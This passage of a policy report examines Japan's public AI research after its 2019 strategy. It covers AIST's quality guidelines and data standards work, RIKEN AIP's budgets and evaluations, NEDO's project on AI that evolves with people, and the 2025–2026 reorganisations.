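The traffic-light method depends on developers knowing what the system is for. With generative AI they often do not, because a system that produces text or images can do many different jobs depending on what a user types. AIST's *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン*, published on 26 May 2025, explains two ways in which generative AI differs. The company that trains a large general-purpose model cannot know all its eventual uses, while the company that builds a service on it usually has no say in the training. The model may also reproduce some of its training data, because its output is as varied as those data.

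AIST wrote mainly for companies that build services on other firms' models, since few organisations can train the most advanced ones. It listed ten broad qualities, including reliability, security, safety, privacy and fairness. It also suggested controls for each part of the system, such as the standing instructions to the model, the files it searches and the filters on its inputs and outputs. These controls let a company improve its service even if it cannot change the underlying model.

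The committee left most malicious use out of the guideline, reasoning that voluntary advice would not stop people who intend harm. It also covered broad social effects, such as job losses, only briefly. These limits are reasonable for a manual on product quality, but they exclude much of what people fear about AI.

AIST followed this with *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), for systems that combine text, images and other kinds of data. It includes a new measure of whether a system correctly matches the same thing across different kinds of data, such as an object in a picture and the words that refer to it. According to Oiwa, the first guideline took about four years to prepare and the generative AI one about two. Generative AI was already in wide use when that guideline appeared.

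### International data standards

The strategy called for an international standard for AI quality assurance. AIST's clearest contribution towards one is its work on the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers the quality of data for AI and now has five parts. AIST reports that Kyoung-Sook Kim, a deputy director of AIST AIRC, and colleagues led the development of part 2, on measures of data quality, and wrote its draft. Kim also became interim convenor in January 2024 and helped publish the other parts.

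European standards bodies have adopted at least one part of the series. CEN approved *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European version of part 4, on 18 May 2025, and its members must now make it a national standard. Part 4 covers the process of managing data quality. AIST drafted a different part, but the adoption of part 4 shows that the series matters outside Japan.

AIST's role in drafting the standard is evidence of influence, which was one of the strategy's aims. Publication proves that experts from different countries agreed on a text, but not that companies follow the standard or that their systems make fewer mistakes. The series is also narrower than the target, since good data are only one part of AI quality.

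### Speech and language

The ministers assigned speech and translation to NICT, but the other centres also worked on language. By spring 2025 AIST had released two adaptable Japanese speech models, Izanami and Kushinada. Users can easily improve Izanami with their own data, while Kushinada performs well at recognising speech and emotion. AIST designed both for use where labelled recordings are scarce, such as with the speech of older people, and plans to improve recognition of Japanese dialects. RIKEN AIP announced a large language model, LLM-jp-13B v2.0, in April 2024.

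The overlap may be useful, because speech technology for older people and dialect speakers fits the strategy's aim of inclusion. It also means that progress in Japanese language technology may not be NICT's achievement, and that AIST's and RIKEN's models are not evidence that NICT met its targets. Progress in NICT's field is relatively easy to measure. A fair test would compare its speech recognition error rates, or independent ratings of its translations, with those of rival systems on the same material, before and after 2019. To assess performance for visitors and residents from other Asian countries, the results would need to be separate for each language, because a good average can hide poor performance in the languages with the least data.

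## Budgets, formal evaluations and the reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

In October 2019 the core centres told the Cabinet Office about the obstacles to the research ministers had just requested. RIKEN AIP's budget rose slightly the next year, stayed level until FY2023 and then fell. The ministries and agencies that funded the research have also had it evaluated, mostly with favourable results. Reviewers assessed whether each centre or project was worthwhile and well run, which is easier to judge than whether Japan had caught up.

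### What the centres lacked in 2019

Besides low pay and the rising cost of computing, the centres faced a shortage of candidates. They told the Cabinet Office that very few doctoral students and researchers in Japan worked on basic machine-learning theory, which ministers had made the first area of AI Core, so there were few people to hire at any salary.

The centres also complained about rules and support. Pay and performance reviews followed a rigid civil-service pattern. National institutes had to fit contracts and spending into fixed multi-year planning periods, so they struggled to run projects that continued from one period into the next. Researchers on fixed-term contracts worried about their careers, and foreign team leaders had trouble finding housing. The centres were short of engineers and of staff who could negotiate contracts or handle personal data.

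Officials planned to agree on a general response by March 2020 and work out the details the following year. Pay was the centres' main complaint, but officials assumed that the existing pay system was unlikely to improve and asked how else the centres might attract young researchers.

A more practical idea for computing was to share AIST's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) computer. AIST AIRC wanted RIKEN and NICT to use it. RIKEN AIP suggested that every centre install its software there, so that companies could try the latest methods and report back. The Cabinet Office did not estimate what this would cost.

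### RIKEN AIP's budget since 2019

RIKEN AIP has the clearest budget record of the core centres. The table shows its budget alongside spending on the largest METI project considered here, a NEDO project on AI that evolves with people.

| Fiscal year | RIKEN AIP (billion yen) | NEDO project (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.05 | Not yet started |
| 2020 | 3.25 | 2.70 |
| 2021 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
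| 2022 | 3.25 | 3.41 |
| 2023 | 3.25 | 2.42 |
| 2024 | 3.08 (draft budget) | 2.36 |
| 2025 | 2.8 | Ended |
| 2026 | 2.7 | Ended |

The first budget after the strategy gave RIKEN AIP an extra 198 million yen, or 6.5%, according to the yearly figures in *「AIP:人工知能/ビッグデータ/IoT/サイバーセキュリティ統合プロジェクト」の中間評価結果* (2022), by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI). This was a modest increase for a centre that ministers had told to aim to lead the world. MEXT's *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センター（AIP）のこれまでの取組について* (2024) records a cut to 3.08 billion yen. By FY2026 the budget was about 17% below its FY2020 level, before allowing for inflation.

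MEXT's figures for the centre's budget are not always consistent. In a January 2023 progress sheet, the ministry gave 3.58 billion yen for FY2021 and 3.80 billion for FY2023. The higher amounts may include supplementary budgets. On either set of figures, the centre's budget was smaller in FY2026 than when ministers adopted the strategy.

The two most recent figures come from MEXT's *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について* (2026) and are partly estimates. For its first ten years the centre received its own subsidy. MEXT now funds it through RIKEN's operating grant, a much larger sum that covers the whole institute. This may make the centre more secure, since its funding no longer depends on a programme with an end date, but outsiders will find it harder to see how much the centre receives.

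MEXT's figures leave out AIST AIRC and NICT, which belong to other ministries. The NEDO figures cannot be used as AIST AIRC's budget, because NEDO divided that money among many universities and companies, and they do not show what the country spent on ABCI. The available figures therefore show that the strategy brought RIKEN AIP no lasting budget increase, but they do not show what happened to the budgets of the core centres as a group.

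### Larger sums outside the core centres

RIKEN AIP and the AIP Network Laboratory make up the AIP Project, a MEXT programme that dates from FY2016. The Laboratory is a grant programme run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, and is separate from the similarly named AI Japan R&D Network. JST uses the Laboratory to find and support new AI research, encourage grant holders to work together and train young researchers.

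The Laboratory has a far larger budget than RIKEN AIP. MEXT put the Laboratory's budget at 9.4 billion yen for FY2026, up from 8.4 billion the year before, although both figures are estimates within JST's operating grant. The Laboratory's grants range from a few million yen for a young researcher to 500 million for a team over five and a half years.

Only some of this money is for the subjects that ministers emphasised in 2019. The Laboratory also supports work on biology, mathematics and computer networks. In April 2026 it had 339 projects, of which seven were in the area for trustworthy AI systems. Projects vary greatly in size, and those outside this area may also contribute to trustworthy AI, so the count is only a rough guide to priorities.

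MEXT has also put new money for trustworthy AI into the National Institute of Informatics, which is not a core centre. The institute builds open language models and studies how they work, to make generative AI more transparent and reliable. It received 4.7 billion yen for this in the FY2025 supplementary budget, which was more than RIKEN AIP's annual budget, and another 0.8 billion yen in the FY2026 budget.

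RIKEN AIP's budget shrank while MEXT was spending more on competitive grants and generative AI, so the decline is not evidence that the government lost interest in AI research. There are good reasons for the shift, since grants reach researchers across the country and few people in 2019 foresaw how important language models would become. But it departs from the strategy's original idea of rebuilding public research around a few national centres.

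### The 2020 evaluation of RIKEN AIP

MEXT's Information Committee, a panel of outside experts, evaluated RIKEN AIP in the first half of 2020. Under the committee's plan, members would read the centre's own report on its work and then meet for about three hours. The director would speak for ten minutes, and the heads of the three research groups would share an hour, including questions. After more questions and a discussion, each member would give marks out of five and write comments.

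The committee used three criteria:

- necessity: whether the research was scientifically important, had pioneering goals and fitted government policy;
- effectiveness: whether it helped to produce discoveries and train researchers;
- efficiency: whether the centre had a suitable plan and organisation.

The committee rated the centre highly on all three and recommended that it continue. It praised the director for quickly bringing together researchers from Japan and abroad, and thought the centre had a strong presence for its limited budget. By then RIKEN AIP had 110 full-time researchers and joint research contracts with 44 companies. The committee also cited the centre's strengthened work on Trusted Quality AI as evidence that it responded to new needs.

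Its advice was more critical than its marks. It strongly urged the centre to produce a new strategy quickly, saying a clear one was essential to leading the world. It also wanted more cooperation between research groups and suggested that the centre review pay and working conditions.

These criteria were a poor test of the strategy's ambitions. The closest thing to a numerical standard was "several" new basic technologies, and the committee did not compare RIKEN AIP with any foreign institute. The committee itself feared that paper counts and similar measures could not capture what the country wanted from such research, and wrote that evaluators urgently needed new milestones and kinds of evidence.

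Three years later, in its January 2023 sheet, MEXT still relied on simple counts of prizes at major conferences, partner institutions, trials in real settings and new basic technologies. Prizes had risen from 21 to an expected 31. The counts of trials and technologies never exceeded three, too few to be much use in assessing a centre with dozens of teams.

Six of the committee's 22 members, including a deputy director of RIKEN AIP, took no part in the evaluation because of conflicts of interest. But the other 16 were working for the ministry that funded the centre, and much of their evidence came from the centre.

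### A check on the evaluation

CSTI examined MEXT's evaluation in March 2022. In its draft findings, CSTI judged the process appropriate but found it somewhat unclear whether the committee had applied each criterion objectively.

CSTI also asked what had been done about criticisms it made before the centre opened. It had wanted MEXT to agree on a shared roadmap and a clear division of responsibilities with METI and MIC. MEXT replied by quoting the evaluation's description of AI Strategy 2019 and of the centres' joint work on the AI Japan R&D Network. CSTI had also asked for better employment conditions, and MEXT replied by quoting a passage about how many researchers the centre had hired.

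Some of CSTI's reviewers noticed that these replies did not answer the questions. In comments that CSTI (2022) collected in a separate paper, one objected that MEXT's committee had assessed recruitment but not working conditions. Another thought the committee should have evaluated RIKEN AIP's contribution to the AI Japan R&D Network. The OECD later listed no evaluation of the network either. CSTI's draft conclusions include neither objection.

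Cooperation between the centres on explainable AI was also slow. AIST AIRC asked for RIKEN's help with it in October 2019. In June 2021 the cabinet was still telling the core centres to consider how to work together on the subject and to start that fiscal year (MEXT, *AIPプロジェクトに関するCSTI中間評価に関するご報告と今後の対応について*, 2022).

### NEDO's project on AI that evolves with people

The strategy gave METI until FY2030 to develop AI that improves by working with people and helps them improve in turn. NEDO pursued this goal in a project that ran from FY2020 to FY2024 and cost 13.85 billion yen, all of it public money. Universities, companies and research institutes worked on 19 themes, two of which NEDO ended early after a review.

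One part of the project dealt with AI that can explain its decisions and learn from human knowledge, another with evaluating and managing trustworthy AI, and a third with building AI from little data. Some themes belonged to more than one part, so NEDO did not separate the spending by part. The 13.85 billion yen is therefore not the amount it spent on trustworthy AI alone.

NEDO at first set very broad goals for 2030. The project was to help raise labour productivity in fields such as manufacturing and medicine by 20% from its 2020 level, and Japan's share of the world market for software that automates office work from a forecast 8% to 12%. NEDO later accepted that it could not easily trace such changes to a single project. Before a mid-term review in 2022, it added the narrower goal of turning at least five themes into businesses with annual sales of 1 billion yen each by FY2030.

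Anyone can check the new goal, but it is much smaller. Five such businesses would together earn about $33 million a year at the exchange rate NEDO used, whereas the original market-share goal implied about $1.5 billion in extra sales for Japan. NEDO hopes to close the gap by exceeding the sales target and letting other companies use techniques it has published.

NEDO wanted a quarter of the themes, or five, to have begun developing a product by the end of the project. It counted 17 attempts to build a business, five of which had already started trading. Some themes were counted twice, but NEDO still passed the target easily.

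NEDO funded AIST's work on evaluating trustworthy AI until FY2023. The targets were to use AIST's quality guideline in at least three real cases and to build a set of testing tools. NEDO reported ten or more cases, and AIST released the tools under the name Qunomon. About 50 companies have also joined a group that shares experience of managing AI quality. This is better evidence of use than attendance at AIST's courses.

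### What NEDO's reviewers found

Seven outside reviewers assessed the finished project on 31 October 2025. Kazuhiro Ueda, a cognitive scientist at the University of Tokyo, chaired the panel, and other members came from universities, Fujitsu, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and an investment firm. According to NEDO's minutes, the reviewers praised the choice of a difficult subject and the help NEDO gave researchers with patents and business plans.

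They were less satisfied with the evidence for the project's main idea. Ueda found it hard to see how the separate themes contributed to the overall goal. Tomoko Matsui of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics asked how NEDO had measured whether people and AI improved together. NEDO's officials said each theme had measured this in some form, but admitted they had no good way to measure it across the project.

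Ueda also thought the results in basic technology were weaker than those close to practical use. NEDO pointed to AIST's quality work and to a method that generates training images from mathematical formulas, so developers do not have to collect them from the internet. It counted 128 papers at highly ranked conferences and 22 in leading journals. But the project manager said he could not judge academic quality beyond such rankings, and NEDO had not tracked how often other researchers cited the work.

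The sales forecasts were also uncertain. NEDO had found eight plans for businesses that would reach 1 billion yen in annual sales, and Ueda asked whether anyone outside the project had assessed the sales goal. NEDO replied that two businesses had raised venture capital, but that it relied on the companies' own targets for the rest.

Matsui's question about safety matters most for the strategy. She had the impression that researchers in few of the themes had examined the risks of their own systems. NEDO answered that it had told researchers about AIST's guidelines and had begun a separate project on AI safety in FY2025, but agreed that more could have been done in some themes. Although one part of the project was devoted to trustworthy AI, risk assessment does not seem to have become routine in the rest.

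The review is useful because the panel asked hard questions and NEDO published the answers. However, the funder organised the review, and the panel relied on evidence from the funder and its researchers. The panel could establish that the project met its milestones, but not what the same researchers would have achieved without it. It also had no reason to consider RIKEN or NICT. MEXT's evaluation of RIKEN AIP has the same limits, so the two together do not amount to an evaluation of the strategy.

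### RIKEN AIP after its first ten years

RIKEN AIP's subsidy was due to end in March 2026. By January 2024 no one had decided what would follow, which was already making it difficult to start projects and hire researchers, according to MEXT's *AIP センターの今後の在り方に関する検討について* (2024). The Information Committee therefore began another review.

Masashi Sugiyama (2024) presented the centre's case in February 2024, in *これまでの成果と今後のAIPの在り方について*. The centre had 137 full-time researchers in December 2023, about a quarter more than in January 2020, and 40% of them were foreign. It had evidently managed to recruit despite the obstacles of 2019 and a nearly flat budget. The figures do not include any good candidates who turned it down.

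The committee reported on 22 March 2024 in MEXT's *AIP センターの今後の在り方について*. It wrote that American companies led the development of AI and that many critics considered Japan far behind. But it judged some of RIKEN AIP's work among the best in the world, naming its theory of learning from imperfect labels and its earthquake simulations. It recommended that the centre continue after FY2025 as a national hub for AI research.

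The committee also wanted clearer goals for the centre as a whole and a quicker response to new developments, much as it had in 2020. It asked for more attractive pay and employment terms, more than four years after the centres had complained about both. Unlike the 2020 evaluation, this one was mainly a plan for the future. The committee gave no marks and did not consider whether another institute could do the same work better or more cheaply.

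RIKEN AIP adopted the recommended structure in April 2026. It now has three research fields:

- Mathematical Intelligence, which covers the principles of machine learning, including learning from unreliable data and identifying causes;
- Physical Intelligence, for AI that can cope with a changing real environment;
- Domain Intelligence, which applies AI to medicine, disasters and scientific research.

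Much of the 2019 agenda for basic theory remains in the first field. The organisation of work on trustworthy AI has changed more. One of the centre's three original groups was devoted to AI in society, including ethics, law and personal data. Under the new plan, researchers in all three fields are to work on safety and ethics as part of their other research. This could bring safety into more projects, but the subject may also get less attention if it is not the main focus of any field.

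### AIST's new institute and the "Science of AI"

AIST had reorganised a year earlier, in April 2025, setting up a new institute for Intelligent Platforms (IPRI) to speed up the practical use of trustworthy AI. AIST lists the institute's three fields as AI safety management, computing and the use of data. Yutaka Oiwa and Kyoung-Sook Kim, who worked on AIST's quality guidelines and data standards, are deputy directors. AIST AIRC still works on explainable AI, so any assessment of AIST's record on trustworthy AI after 2025 needs to cover both IPRI and AIRC.

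Japan had passed an AI law and adopted a new national AI plan by the time of MEXT's discussion draft of 29 June 2026. In the draft, MEXT distinguishes using AI to do science from two kinds of research on AI itself. "Science for AI" uses knowledge from fields such as mathematics and brain science to build better AI systems. "Science of AI" means studying how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do, so that people can predict and control their behaviour. Its purpose is to make AI safer, more reliable, more transparent and easier to explain.

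This is close to the strategy's targets for deep-learning theory and explanation, whose deadlines had both passed when MEXT wrote the draft. MEXT clearly does not regard the problem as solved, but that does not show that the earlier research failed, because today's models are far larger and more capable than those of 2019.

The draft is also less definite than the strategy was. MEXT lists 13 possible research directions in no order of priority, including the inner workings of AI, explanation, reliability and control. It argues that AI now changes too quickly to predict conditions several years ahead, and proposes regular reviews and steady support for basic research. It leaves open which subjects Japan should concentrate on and what the country's strengths are.
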